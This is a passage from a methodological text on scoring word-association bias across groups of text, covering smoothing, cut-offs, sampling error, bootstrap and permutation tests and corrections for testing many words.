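Kilgarriff, in *Simple maths for keywords*, proposes a ratio score with one adjustable setting. It converts each word's count to a rate per million words, adds a constant N to both rates, and divides one by the other:

score = (rate in the first text + N) / (rate in the second text + N)

His example uses three invented words. "Obscurish" occurs 10 times per million words in one text and never in the other. "Middling" occurs 200 and 100 times, and "common" occurs 12,000 and 10,000 times.

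| | N = 1 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "obscurish" | 11.0 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| "middling" | 1.99 | 1.50 | 1.09 |
| "common" | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

Each value of N ranks a different word first. Kilgarriff regards this as an advantage, because some researchers want to find rare words and others common ones. He set the default to 100 in Sketch Engine, a program for analysing text collections. According to its guidance, users should change N by factors of ten, because smaller changes rarely have a noticeable effect.

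He also compared student essays in the arts and humanities with essays in the social sciences. With N = 10, the top words included "poem", "historian" and "verb". With N = 1,000, they included "his", "he", "she" and "her", which showed that the essays differed in grammar as well as topic. Only "god" was in the top fifteen for both values of N.

The formula also links the ratio score to the max-minus-min score. For two groups with rates r₁ and r₂, where r₁ is the higher, the ratio score equals 1 + (r₁ − r₂) / (r₂ + N). When N is zero, this is the plain ratio. When N is far larger than any rate, the denominator is nearly the same for every word, so the ranking is nearly the same as by difference. For the highest and lowest rates in the example, N = 100 gives scores of 3.0 for "nurse" and 1.32 for "family", while N = 1,000 gives 1.20 and 1.25, which reverses their order.

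Because N is added to each rate, two groups with equal rates always get a ratio of 1, whatever their sizes. But the score ignores how much text each rate is based on. In group C, which has 10,000 tokens, a single occurrence is a rate of 100 per million, equal to the default N. A word absent from C would get the same score if C had 10 million tokens, although its absence would then be much stronger evidence of a low rate.

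Kilgarriff rejected significance tests. These tests check whether a difference could have arisen if words occurred at random, and he objects that this hypothesis is "patently untrue" of language, so we learn nothing by refuting it. With enough text, even a trivial difference will be statistically significant. Evert, on the other hand, classes Kilgarriff's method among heuristics that "lack any statistical foundation". Kilgarriff's objection is a good reason not to rank words by significance alone, but a weaker reason to ignore chance altogether, since a researcher still needs some way to tell that C's zero for "nurse" means little.

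### Log-odds with an informative prior

Monroe and colleagues combine smoothing with an estimate of uncertainty. Many studies of association bias now use versions of their method, which compares two groups in five steps:

1. Count the word in each group's text (y₁ and y₂), and count all the tokens in each text (n₁ and n₂).
2. Choose a background text and a mass M, and give the word a pseudo-count a, equal to M times its share of the background.
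3. Compute the smoothed log-odds ratio:

   δ = ln[ (y₁ + a) / (n₁ + M − y₁ − a) ] − ln[ (y₂ + a) / (n₂ + M − y₂ − a) ]

4. Estimate the variance of δ, meaning how much it would vary by chance:

   variance ≈ 1 / (y₁ + a) + 1 / (y₂ + a)

5. Divide δ by the square root of the variance to get the z-score, and rank the words by it.

Even if the groups use a word at the same underlying rate, its z-score will fall above 1.96 or below -1.96 about 5% of the time by chance. A study that tests thousands of words therefore needs a stricter threshold.

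With M = 1,000 and the same pooled background as before, the log-odds ratio between groups A and B is 0.29 for "family" and 1.37 for "nurse". The variances are 0.006 and 0.245, so the z-scores are 3.8 and 2.8. "Nurse" has the larger imbalance, but "family" ranks higher because there is more evidence for its imbalance. Between A and C, the log-odds ratio for "nurse" is 2.9, but the z-score is only 1.0. This z-score is rough because the variance formula assumes that real counts are much larger than pseudo-counts. Still, it fits the earlier estimate that the zero count could easily be due to chance.

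Monroe and colleagues tried several methods on the same US Senate speeches about abortion. Ranking by raw counts made "the", "of" and "and" Republican words because Republicans spoke more. The table shows some of the top words from four other methods. Monroe and colleagues counted word stems, which are written here as full words.

| Method | Democratic words | Republican words |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in rates | to, my, and, for | the, of, not, be |
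| Log-odds ratio, including words only one party used | bankruptcy, ratify, church | infant, Chinese, industry |
| Log-odds ratio, excluding those words | treaty, abroad, privacy | perfect, subsidy, percent |
| Log-odds ratio with a Laplace prior | women, decision, family | kill, baby, procedure |

The difference in rates picked out babies as a Republican theme and women as a Democratic one, but function words were mixed in with the topical words. The z-score with a small, equal pseudo-count for every word showed the main disagreement much more clearly. Republicans talked about the baby and the details of the procedure, and Democrats talked about women and their right to choose. Some function words, such as "the", "of" and "my", still ranked high. With an informative prior, "alive", "infant", "brutal", "brain" and "necessary" replaced "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" in the top twenty Republican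 words. Fewer words also passed the 1.96 threshold.

Much of this change comes from the background text, which Monroe and colleagues took from Senate speeches on many topics. "The" is as common there as in speeches on abortion, so it received many pseudo-counts, which pulled its score towards zero. "Infant" is presumably rare in speeches about taxes or defence, so it received few and kept most of its score. Monroe and colleagues set M at 500 words per party per day, roughly the average amount each party said on a topic. These pseudo-counts had almost no effect on topics with a lot of speech, such as defence, but outweighed the data on topics with very little.

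The Laplace prior in the last row of the table instead sets small differences to exactly zero, which leaves a short list of words but requires much more computation. As a check, Monroe and colleagues applied it to speeches congratulating home-state sports teams, where they expected no party difference. Only "football", "great" and "women" showed any leaning, and it was very slight. They also used the informative prior to compare female and male Democrats on abortion, and the clearest difference was whether senators referred to "a woman" or "a mother".

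A common word can rank high even after a correction for chance. In Kessler's film review data, "and" occurred 1,637 times in positive reviews and 1,179 times in about as many negative ones, a gap too large to attribute to chance. An informative prior in the style of Monroe and colleagues pushed "and" down sharply, but it also pushed "fun" and "entertaining" below the significance threshold. Researchers who use such a prior to suppress function words are therefore judging which differences are interesting as well as correcting for noise.

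### Variants under the same name

Later studies cite this method or use its name but set it up differently. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) takes its background from 10,000 prompts in a collection of chatbot conversations. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), a study of caste and religion in model-written stories, pools all the stories and uses their raw word counts as the pseudo-counts. The pseudo-counts therefore add up to at least as many words as the stories of the two groups being compared combined.

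Such a strong prior limits how large a difference the method can report. If two groups have equal amounts of text, their smoothed rates cannot differ by more than a factor of two, even for a word that only one group uses. Applying this setting to groups A and B alone reduces the ratio for "nurse" from 4 to 1.5. The z-score for "nurse" falls from 2.8 to 1.7, below the usual threshold, while "family" falls from 3.8 to 2.2 and stays above it.

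*InsideOut* (2025), a study of model-written interview scripts set in different cultures, reports a "log-odds ratio" that omits the size of each text. It adds α to the word's count in one culture's scripts and to its count in all the others, then takes the logarithm of the first sum divided by the second. This distorts the score whenever the two texts differ in length. Suppose the other cultures' scripts are nine times as long in total, and two words are each five times as common in the target culture's scripts as in the others. If the first word occurs 50 times in the target scripts and 90 times in the others, its z-score is about −3.3, while a second word that occurs 5 and 9 times scores about −1.1. Both words look uncharacteristic of the culture, and the one with ten times as much evidence ranks lower.

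All these z-scores also have the weakness of treating every token as a separate observation. But researchers collect whole texts, and a word that appears once in a text is likely to appear there again. Mildenberger (2023) points out in *Assessing keyness using permutation tests* that scores vary much more from sample to sample than token-based formulas imply. If all 20 occurrences of "nurse" in group A came from one story, its z-score would still be 2.8. Gries (2025) recommends measuring a word's frequency, its association with a text and its spread across texts separately. Kilgarriff instead adjusts the count, using a formula that leaves it unchanged for evenly spread words but reduces it to little more than one for a word found in only one short text.

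### Minimum counts

A minimum-count cut-off drops words seen fewer than a set number of times. Valentini and colleagues exclude words with fewer than 100 occurrences in Wikipedia, and *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence* (Rekabsaz, West and colleagues, 2018) excludes those with fewer than 200. Of the roughly 222,000 words that Valentini and colleagues kept, about 116,000 occurred no more than 316 times, so raising the cut-off to 317 would have removed more than half of them.

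Valentini and colleagues also found that gender scores vary more among rare words than among common ones, which is the usual argument for a cut-off. Monroe and colleagues argue that a cut-off only shifts the problem to words just above it. They cite *Freakonomics*, which ranked baby names in California by the mothers' average education and required at least ten babies per name. The top names included Lucienne and Glynnis for girls and Dov and Akiva for boys. Monroe and colleagues suspect that most of these names barely passed the minimum. With a cut-off of 100, the same ranking would favour names given to just over 100 babies. This criticism applies to ratios and averages. In a max-minus-min ranking, rare words usually rank near the bottom, so a minimum count mostly removes words that would not have ranked high anyway.

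A cut-off can remove a small group's distinctive words. In the example, "temple" has the highest score of the three words but occurs only 30 times, because group C has so little text. A cut-off of 100 occurrences across all groups would remove it. A word that appeared only in group A's text, at the same rate of 0.0030, would occur 300 times and be kept.

Requiring a minimum count in every group does not solve this. A word needs a rate of 5 per thousand to occur 50 times in group C, but only 0.5 per thousand in group A. Even "family" would miss the minimum in group C. The researcher could keep the word by dropping group C from the study.

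A per-group minimum count can also exclude words unevenly in real text. In *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) counted words near "she" and "he" in the Pile. They could score only words that occurred at least once near each pronoun, which amounts to a per-group minimum of one. About 66% of the vocabulary occurred near "he", 44% near "she" and 42% near both. The rule therefore excluded the words that occurred near "he" but never near "she", about 24% of the vocabulary, and those that occurred near "she" but never near "he", about 2%. They note that some of the imbalance may come from Spanish text, where "he" is a form of the verb "to have".

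Other label words left even fewer usable scores. "She" and "he" gave scores for 55,476 words, "aunt" and "uncle" for 5,173, and "herself" and "himself" for none. The paper does not explain why the last pair gave no scores. A collection as large as the Pile surely contains both words many times, so an earlier processing step probably removed them.

Grouping related words can make it possible to include some that are too rare to analyze alone. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* reports a statistically significant gender association for "nurture" in Wikipedia but not for its rarer synonym "nourish". A researcher who tested only "nourish" could not tell whether the word had no gender association or appeared too rarely to show one.

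### Minimum gaps

Under a minimum-gap cut-off, a word counts as biased only if its score exceeds a threshold. With the max-minus-min score, this also filters words by frequency. A word's score cannot exceed its highest rate in any group, so a threshold of 0.0005 excludes every word that occurs less than once per 2,000 tokens in every group, however uneven its rates are.

The table applies several rules to the three example words. No two of them have the same pattern of survival.

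| Rule for keeping a word | "family" (400, 300, 30) | "nurse" (20, 5, 0) | "temple" (0, 0, 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 20 occurrences in total | kept | kept | kept |
| At least 100 occurrences in total | kept | dropped | dropped |
| At least 50 occurrences in every group | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| Max-minus-min score of at least 0.0005 | kept | dropped | kept |
| Highest rate at least twice the lowest | dropped | kept | kept |

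Rekabsaz and colleagues assumed that a randomly chosen word is probably unbiased, so they used the average absolute score as their threshold, which was 0.036 for one of their measures and 0.051 for another. This makes it easy to pick out the most biased words in one text, but it is a poor way to compare texts. If every score in a second text were twice as high, the threshold would double too, and the same words would count as biased. Some words will exceed the average unless all the absolute scores are equal.

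Belem and colleagues used a cut-off to find sentences without gendered language. They kept a sentence only if every word's PMI with "she" and PMI with "he" differed by no more than a chosen cut-off. A cut-off of 0.65 left 26% of WinoBias, a test set of sentences about occupations. They tested language models with cut-offs of 0.80 and 0.65 and with no cut-off, and the fairness results barely changed. That makes their conclusion more convincing than if they had used a single cut-off.

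Some software combines a minimum count with a significance threshold. According to *Definition of Key-ness*, a help page for the text-analysis program WordSmith, a word is "key" if its frequency is high enough and its p-value low enough to meet limits set by the user. This excludes very rare words and differences that are probably due to chance, but in a large text it keeps many common words with tiny differences, which a minimum difference size would remove.

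### Stop words, label words and windows

Deleting function words, or stop words, can remove "their" as well as "her". Monroe and colleagues think "their" may matter in phrases such as "women and their doctors". They cite a textbook reporting that search systems have moved from stop lists of 200–300 words to lists of 7–12 words or none. In Kilgarriff's essays, a standard stop list would have deleted the pronouns that made up much of the N = 1,000 result.

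Deleting stop words before computing rates can also create differences between groups. Suppose two groups both use "doctor" 3 times per thousand words, but stop words make up 50% of one group's text and 40% of the other's. After deletion, the rates are 6 and 5 per thousand, so the word's score rises from 0 to 1 per thousand. Researchers can avoid this by computing rates from the full text and removing stop words only from the final ranking.

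The list must also exclude the words used to assign text to groups. If a study collects ten words on each side of "she" and includes "she" itself, that word makes up at least 1 in 21 tokens of the female text, or 48 per thousand. Its score would far exceed that of "family", but would reflect only how the researcher collected the text.

Related words are harder to classify. Rekabsaz and colleagues separated gender-specific occupations such as "congresswoman" from neutral ones, but their published neutral list includes "chairman", "congressman" and "councilman". Even clearly gendered words can be unreliable labels. When Belem and colleagues replaced "she" and "he" with "wife" and "husband", the resulting word ranking correlated negatively with the rankings from several other gendered pairs, probably because "husband" often appears in text about women.

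Doubling the window width roughly doubles the number of words near each label, so each group has more text and fewer zero counts. Groups whose labels occur more often also have more text. In the Wikipedia data of Valentini and colleagues, the eight male label words occur 24.8 million times and the eight female ones 8.4 million times. A minimum count applied to each gender's text is therefore about three times as strict for women, whatever the window width.

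The stated window width may also differ from the real one. Belem and colleagues removed stop words before applying a window of ten, and Valentini and colleagues removed words below their minimum count before applying theirs. In the sentence "She was one of the first people in the town to train as a nurse", "nurse" is the fourteenth word after "she". Without "was", "of", "the", "in", "to", "as" and "a", it is the sixth, which puts it inside a ten-word window. Changing the stop list or the minimum count can therefore change which words count as near a label, including words that neither rule removes.

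### What a study should report

Readers cannot reconstruct these choices from a list of top words, so a study should state:

- the number of tokens and documents in each group, before and after any deletions
- the smoothing formula, including the pseudo-count, the vocabulary size and the denominator, and the background text and its mass if there is an informative prior
- every minimum count and minimum gap, and whether it applies to the whole text or to each group
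- the stop list, the label words and the window width, and the order in which the program applied them
- how many words each cut-off removed, and how many of those occurred in only one group's text
- whether the main results hold with a different pseudo-count and a different cut-off

The report should also include the raw counts for the main words so readers can check the arithmetic. *Who Gets Which Message?* illustrates its add-one odds ratio with the word "driven", which has 25 occurrences out of 500 in one group and 10 out of 600 in the other. The paper gives a ratio of about 2.47, but its formula gives 2.93 with those counts.

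## Sampling error and the number of groups

Even without pseudo-counts or cut-offs, the max-minus-min score is too high on average. This systematic error, called estimation bias, would occur even in text with no social bias. It arises because a study has only a sample of the text that the same writers or language model could have produced, so a word's rate in the sample differs from its true rate by a sampling error. For any one group, these errors average zero over many samples.

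They do not average out for the highest and lowest rates. The group with the highest observed rate is often one where the error happened to be upward, and the group with the lowest is often one where it was downward. Subtracting the lowest rate from the highest adds the two errors together. The proof is short:

1. Let h be the group with the highest true rate. The highest observed rate is at least as high as h's observed rate, which on average equals h's true rate.
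2. By the same reasoning, the lowest observed rate is on average no higher than the lowest true rate.
3. The observed score is therefore, on average, at least as high as the true score.

This holds for any number of groups of any size.

### Chance scores when all groups are alike

Suppose a word has a true rate of 0.001 in every group, so its true score is zero, and a study collects 10,000 tokens per group. If occurrences are independent, the standard error of each rate, meaning the typical size of its sampling error, is:

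standard error = √(0.001 × 0.999 / 10,000) ≈ 0.00032

If the errors roughly follow a normal distribution, the expected score is the standard error times a constant, d₂, that grows with the number of groups. d₂ is the expected range of independent normal variables with a standard deviation of one (JMP, 2018), and engineers use it to monitor manufacturing. The University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts* lists its values for up to 25 variables, and Minitab's *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()* extends the list to 100 with an approximation.

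The table gives expected scores for this word. In the third column, each group has 10,000 tokens. In the last, the study divides 100,000 tokens equally among the groups.

| Groups | d₂ | Expected score, 10,000 tokens per group | Expected score, 100,000 tokens in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.128 | 0.00036 | 0.00016 |
| 5 | 2.326 | 0.00074 | 0.00052 |
| 10 | 3.078 | 0.00097 | 0.00097 |
| 20 | 3.735 | 0.00118 | 0.00167 |

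With ten groups that all have the same true rate, the expected score is about as large as that rate. A reader who saw only the score might conclude that some group's text used the word far more than another's. Adding groups raises the expected score even when each new group brings its own 10,000 tokens, and raises it faster when the groups share a fixed amount of text. Splitting groups can also change the true rates, which is a separate effect. Halving the expected score takes four times as much text.

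Common words get the largest scores by chance. If "the" has a true rate of 0.06 in all ten groups, its expected score with 10,000 tokens per group is 0.0073, more than seven times that of the word with a rate of 0.001. But rare words have larger errors relative to their own rates. This relative error is roughly d₂ divided by the square root of the word's expected number of occurrences per group. With ten groups, it is 97% for a word expected to occur 10 times per group and 10% for a word expected to occur 1,000 times.

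When groups differ in size, the smallest one contributes most of the noise. In the earlier example, groups A and B have 100,000 tokens each, C has 10,000, and "family" scores 0.0010. If all three groups used "family" at the pooled rate of 0.0035, the expected score would still be about 0.0006, and a score of 0.0010 or more would occur about 14% of the time. Without group C, the score is still 0.0010, but a score that high would occur by chance only about once in 7,000 samples. Adding C therefore makes a well-supported difference between A and B look like possible noise.

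*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes how researchers who ignore sampling error can raise false alarms about random fluctuations or miss small but real disparities between large groups.

### Why averaging does not help

The error is smaller when the true difference is large, because chance then rarely changes which group has the highest measured rate. With two groups of 10,000 tokens and true rates of 0.001 and 0.002, the score is too high by about 0.000015 on average, compared with 0.00036 when both rates are 0.001.

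This uneven error distorts comparisons between scores. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) studied audits that compare a predictive model with its updated version. In one example, the original model has a rate of 50% in both groups, and the updated model has 50% in one group and 55% in the other. The audit uses 500 observations from one group and 2,000 from the other. On average, sampling error inflates the original model's absolute gap by 1.99 percentage points and the updated model's by only 0.04. The audit would therefore measure an average increase of 3.05 points when the true increase is 5.

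Averaging over ten reporting periods would leave that expected result at 3.05 points. The standard deviation would fall to 31.6% of its value for one period, so the estimates would cluster more tightly around a value that is too high. Averaging max-minus-min scores over hundreds of words doesn't remove the inflation either. In a comparison of two language models, the average will usually be inflated more for the model with smaller true differences between groups, or for the one with less text per group.

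### The simulations of Lum and colleagues

Lum and colleagues studied this problem in measures of model performance, such as accuracy and false positive rates. They simulated 5,000 people, divided them evenly into 5 to 150 groups, and gave each group a true performance level. The levels were equally spaced from a lower limit up to 90%. They tried several lower limits, including 90% itself, which makes all groups equal. They ran each setting 1,000 times and compared six summaries of the observed levels with the same summaries of the true ones. The six were the max-minus-min difference, highest-to-lowest ratio, variance and generalised entropy index described earlier, plus the largest and the average distance of a group from the mean.

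All six came out too high, and the error grew with the number of groups. Based on the range constants, if a model is right 90% of the time for every group, the expected max-minus-min gap in measured accuracy is about 2 percentage points with 5 groups of 1,000 people and 7 points with 20 groups of 250.

Lum and colleagues describe a developer who checks a text classifier for disparities between 15 age groups and between 40 languages. If people are spread evenly across the groups, the developer will tend to find a larger disparity by language even if the true disparities are identical. They add that the sizes of the groups also matter, since a few groups of very uneven size can produce more error than many groups of equal size.

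### A correction for the variance

For the variance, Lum and colleagues derive the error exactly. Each observed value is a true value plus an independent sampling error, so the errors add their own spread to the true spread. With K groups and a standard error of σₖ for group k:

average observed variance = true variance + (1/K) × Σ σₖ²

The correction is to estimate each squared standard error and subtract their average. Applied to word rates, with Yₖ as group k's observed rate and nₖ as its number of tokens, this gives:

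corrected variance = observed variance − (1/K) × Σ Yₖ(1 − Yₖ) / nₖ

If the result is negative, the researcher reports zero. William Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954 to combine results from different experiments. In simulations by Lum and colleagues, its estimates centred on the true variance.

A corrected score still needs an interval to show its uncertainty, but the usual method, the bootstrap, reintroduces the error that the correction was meant to remove. For each group, a program randomly draws as many observations as the group has, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It recomputes the statistic from these draws and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval, which should contain the true value in about 95% of studies.

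Lum and colleagues tested these intervals with 100 groups, which had either 50 people each or between 10 and 90. True performance was either 80% in every group or spread from 10% to 90% across groups. The table shows how often the nominal 95% interval contained the true variance in 1,000 simulated datasets.

| Group sizes and true performance | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
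| Equal sizes, equal performance | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal performance | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal performance | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal performance | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The ordinary intervals almost always missed, and when all groups truly performed equally, they missed every time. Correcting once was not enough because resampling adds a second layer of noise. The observed rates already contain sampling error, and the bootstrap draws add about as much again. The "double-corrected" estimator subtracts both layers from the variance of each resampled dataset. With Yₖ* as the resampled rate:

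double-corrected variance = variance of the Yₖ* − (1/K) × Σ [2Yₖ*(1 − Yₖ*) / nₖ − Yₖ*(1 − Yₖ*) / nₖ²]

They then applied it to the Adult income dataset, which has records of 48,842 people from a 1994 US census database. They trained a model on 70% of the records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and it was right for 87.3% of the rest. The test data included five racial groups and eight age groups of very uneven sizes. White people made up 86% of the test data, American Indian and Eskimo people 0.9%, and people over 85 only 0.1%, or around 15 people.

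The uncorrected intervals indicated clear disparities by race and age in the true positive rate, the share of high earners the model correctly identified. The double-corrected intervals included zero, so the model may have served all groups equally well, though this result does not prove that it did.

The same reasoning applies to word rates because a word rate, like a model's accuracy, is a share. However, the correction is for the variance, not the max-minus-min score. Subtracting the score expected by chance from the observed score would remove the right amount only for words with no true difference between groups. For other words it would remove too much, by an amount that depends on the unknown true rates.

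Rare words are a further problem, even for the variance. The word "nurse" never appears in group C's text, so the formula estimates the standard error of C's rate as zero, although that rate is the least certain of the three. The bootstrap has the same flaw, because resampling C's text can never produce the word.

### Very small groups

Work from 2025 and 2026 shows how much a few people can affect these measures. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) used max-minus-min gaps to test a method that adjusts a model's decision thresholds to make its predictions more equal across groups. One dataset, COMPAS, contains records of criminal defendants. Its test set had 1,235 people, of whom seven were Asian and one was Native American.

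In a group of one, every rate is either 0% or 100%, so that person can easily set the highest or lowest value. One model's gap in error rates on COMPAS was 1.000, the largest possible, but only 0.296 without two small groups.

Including the small groups also reversed some conclusions. On US census survey data, the adjustment appeared to widen one model's gap in positive predictions from 0.302 to 0.373. Among groups with at least 30 people in the test data, the gap fell to 0.078. Those groups contained 19,970 of the 20,000 people. Across all the datasets, the adjustment appeared to help in 9 of the 14 cases where the original gap was large, and in 13 with the minimum group size.

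Setting a minimum group size makes the measure steadier but excludes people in smaller groups. Lum and colleagues warn that this may further marginalise already marginalised groups. An alternative is to leave small groups out of the max-minus-min score but report their rates separately with intervals, so readers can see how uncertain those rates are. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) proposes the MATCH Test for judging whether a small group's result is meaningful or an artefact of sampling. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, no existing method does all three of these things: measure uncertainty, handle extremely small intersecting groups and work with any fairness measure.

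Scores built on word vectors have a similar weakness. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty in Word Embedding Bias Estimation*, examined two scores that average the distances between group words and stereotype words. They simulated data with no bias and often got results that seemed to show bias, because the significance calculations treat averages as raw observations.

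They proposed a Bayesian model that estimates uncertainty at several levels, and its intervals were fairly wide. They also added control lists of neutral words and of ordinary words about people. Similar lists could be used in studies that count words. If words with no plausible link to any group score as high as "nurse", the score for "nurse" is not good evidence of association bias.

### Words cluster within documents

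All the chance scores so far assume each token is an independent draw. Words cluster within documents, so these scores are too low for real text.

In *Inverse Document Frequency (IDF)*, Church and Gale measured how words cluster within documents, using 85,432 Associated Press stories from 1989. "Somewhat" and "boycott" each occurred about 1,000 times. If the occurrences had fallen at random, each word would have appeared in just over 1,000 stories. "Somewhat" appeared in 979, but "boycott" appeared in only 676, because stories about boycotts repeat the word. The pattern for "boycott" held in all five years they checked.

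They also report the variance of each word's count across stories. Random scattering would give a variance of 0.012, and the actual values were 0.013 for "somewhat", 0.027 for "boycott" and 0.060 for "governors". If stories are of similar length, the standard error of a word's rate is proportional to the square root of this variance, so the true standard error is about 1.5 times the formula's value for "boycott" and 2.2 times for "governors". In the earlier example with ten groups, a word that clustered as much as "boycott" would have an expected score of about 0.0015 instead of 0.00097, and one that clustered as much as "governors" would have about 0.0022. Topical words tend to cluster more than words like "somewhat", and many words that interest bias researchers, such as occupations and crimes, are topical.

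A word's occurrences can be more concentrated when documents are longer. Sharoff's *Know thy corpus!* compares "gastric" and "thoroughly" in the British National Corpus, a collection of about 4,000 texts. Each word occurs about 2,050 times, so the binomial formula gives both the same margin of error, 89 occurrences or 4%. But "gastric" occurs in only 65 texts, many of them from one medical journal, while "thoroughly" occurs in 1,100. When Sharoff averages each word's rate across texts, the margin of error is 72% of the average for "gastric" and 11% for "thoroughly".

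A single book can create an apparent difference between groups. *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) compared fiction by men and women in the same corpus. Men used the name "Matilda" 56.7 times per million words and women 20.2 times. Two common tests that treat tokens as independent gave p-values below 0.0001, so a difference this large would be extremely unlikely if men and women used the name equally often. But all 408 of the men's uses came from one text, and the women's 169 came from four. Four tests that accounted for this uneven spread gave p-values from 0.19 to 0.78, so there was no good evidence of a difference.

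Lijffijt and colleagues and Mildenberger both point out that a stricter significance threshold does not solve the problem, because the error differs from word to word. Two words can have the same token-based score even if one is spread over hundreds of documents and the other comes from a single book.

### Resampling whole documents

One remedy is to run the bootstrap on documents instead of tokens. For each group, the program draws as many documents as the group has, with replacement, then divides the word's count in those documents by their total number of tokens to get a new P(w|g). If one story contains most of a group's uses of "nurse", some samples will include it two or three times and others will leave it out, so the interval will be appropriately wide.

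A bootstrap interval works well for a single group's rate, or for the signed difference between two groups that the researcher chose in advance. It does not work well for the max-minus-min score, for the reason Lum and colleagues found. For ten groups with equal rates and independent tokens, the expected score is 0.00097, and the bootstrap scores would average about 0.0014, so the interval would centre on a value even further from the true score of zero.

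Changing how the program builds the interval is not a reliable solution either. Ceross and Zhu compared two methods on the same 2,000 simulated audits. One takes the middle 95% of bootstrap results, and the other reflects that interval around the original estimate, which might be expected to offset an upward shift. Switching to the reflected interval raised the number of correct firm conclusions from 78 to 376, but it also raised the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43 and reduced the share of intervals that contained the true value from 92.20% to 84.55%.

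Before resampling, Sharoff limits the influence of unusual documents by capping a word's rate in any text where it is far above the word's typical rate in the texts that use it. This gives a steadier estimate of how common the word is in general. It is risky for measuring association bias, because a few texts that repeatedly describe one group as violent may be what the researcher is looking for.

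### Shuffling the group labels

A permutation test sidesteps the bias of the score by asking how high it would be if the labels meant nothing. Mildenberger describes the procedure for two collections of text, and it extends easily to several groups:

1. For each document, record how often the word occurs and how many tokens there are in total.
2. Shuffle the group labels among the documents, keeping the number of documents per group the same.
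3. Recompute each group's rate and the max-minus-min score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times.
5. Count the shuffles whose score is at least as high as the real one, add one, and divide by the number of shuffles plus one. The result is the p-value.

The shuffled scores are too high for the same reasons as the real score, since they come from the same number of groups and the same clustered documents. The comparison is therefore fair even though the score is biased. For "Matilda", every shuffle would put the text with 408 uses in one group or the other, so a large gap would be common. The test also needs no formula for the score's distribution, so researchers can use it with ratios or any other measure.

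The permutation test assumes that documents are independent and that the groups' documents are similar in length and type. Mildenberger considers it suitable for comparing poetry by men and women, for example, but not for comparing written texts with transcribed speech, where a small p-value might reflect the difference between speech and writing. If a study fills each prompt with every group's name, the program should shuffle labels only among texts from the same prompt, so that differences between prompts do not add noise.

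A permutation test shows whether a difference is likely to be real, but it does not correct the size of the score. A tiny group can also widen the range of shuffled scores and hide a difference between large groups, as in the example with group C. Running the test with and without the smallest groups would reveal this.

### Treating documents as the unit

Another option is to compare groups by document share instead of token share. The binomial formula is then reasonable again, with the number of documents in place of the number of tokens.

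The max-minus-min score is still biased upward when it is calculated from document counts, and the bias can be large because there are far fewer documents than tokens. If each of ten groups has 100 documents and a word appears in 10% of them on average, the expected score is about 9 percentage points even when there is no true difference between the groups.

The share of documents that contain a word can depend heavily on text length. Sharoff found 748 words that appear in more than half of the British National Corpus texts, but only seven such words in a collection of web pages, which are much shorter.

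Researchers can keep more information by computing the word's rate in each document and comparing the groups' lists of rates. *Evaluation of keyness metrics* (Sönning, 2023) illustrates the options with two invented collections of ten texts, each 2,000 words long. The example word occurs 130 times in one collection and 22 times in the other.

| Test | What it treats as an observation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
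| Likelihood-ratio test | each token | below 0.0000000000000001 |
| Wilcoxon rank-sum test | each text's rank by word rate | 0.022 |
| t-test | each text's word rate | 0.025 |
| Likelihood-ratio test on text counts | whether each text contains the word | 0.155 |

The token-based result implies near certainty, which 20 texts could hardly justify. The last test is the most conservative because it ignores how often the word occurs in each text. Lijffijt and colleagues recommend the t-test, the rank-sum test or a bootstrap over texts. For most studies of association bias, comparing rates across documents seems the best default, and document shares can be used to check whether a few texts account for the result.

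### Testing thousands of words

Mildenberger compared Irish parliamentary debates from two decades, which contained 193,170 different words. At a threshold of 0.05, a valid test could flag up to 5% of them, or about 9,700 words, even if no word's true rate had changed. The usual token-based test flagged about 40%. Some of these words reflect real changes in what politicians discussed, but clustering and the number of tests make it impossible to tell how many.

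The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 5,000 words, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.00001, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. However, the stricter threshold also means missing many real differences, and permutation tests need much more computing to reach it. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, so reaching 0.00001 would take about 100,000 shuffles per word.

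A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the words a study flags. The standard method sorts the words from the smallest p-value to the largest and gives each a threshold of 0.05 times its position in the list, divided by the number of words tested. It flags every word up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. If it flags 200 words, the researcher should expect no more than about 10 false positives.

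A reader commenting on Language Log's *Corpus-Wide Association Studies* (2012) argued that such corrections should become standard as linguists search whole collections of text for differences. The post compares these searches to genetic studies that test hundreds of thousands of variants for links to disease.

Mildenberger recommends filtering words by significance and ranking them by the size of the difference, since a p-value measures the strength of the evidence, not of the association. A study could therefore keep the words that pass a corrected permutation test and rank them by max-minus-min score. The top scores would still tend to be too high, because words with large upward errors are more likely to reach the top.

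Splitting the data keeps the choice of words and groups from inflating the score. The researcher randomly divides each group's documents into two halves, uses the first half to pick the words and find the groups with the highest and lowest rates for each word, and then measures the difference between those two groups' rates in the second half. Sampling errors in the first half don't affect the second. If the researcher picks the wrong groups from the first half, the result will be too low on average, whereas the ordinary score tends to be too high. When the split-data result and the ordinary score are close, the researcher has good reason to trust the size of the difference.

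## Studies of existing text and label collections

Researchers have counted associations in photo labels, news articles, medical notes and the text collections used to train language models. None of the studies below ranked words by the max-minus-min score across several groups, but one ranked labels by its two-group form, the plain difference, and by nine other scores on the same data.

### One set of photo labels, ten scores

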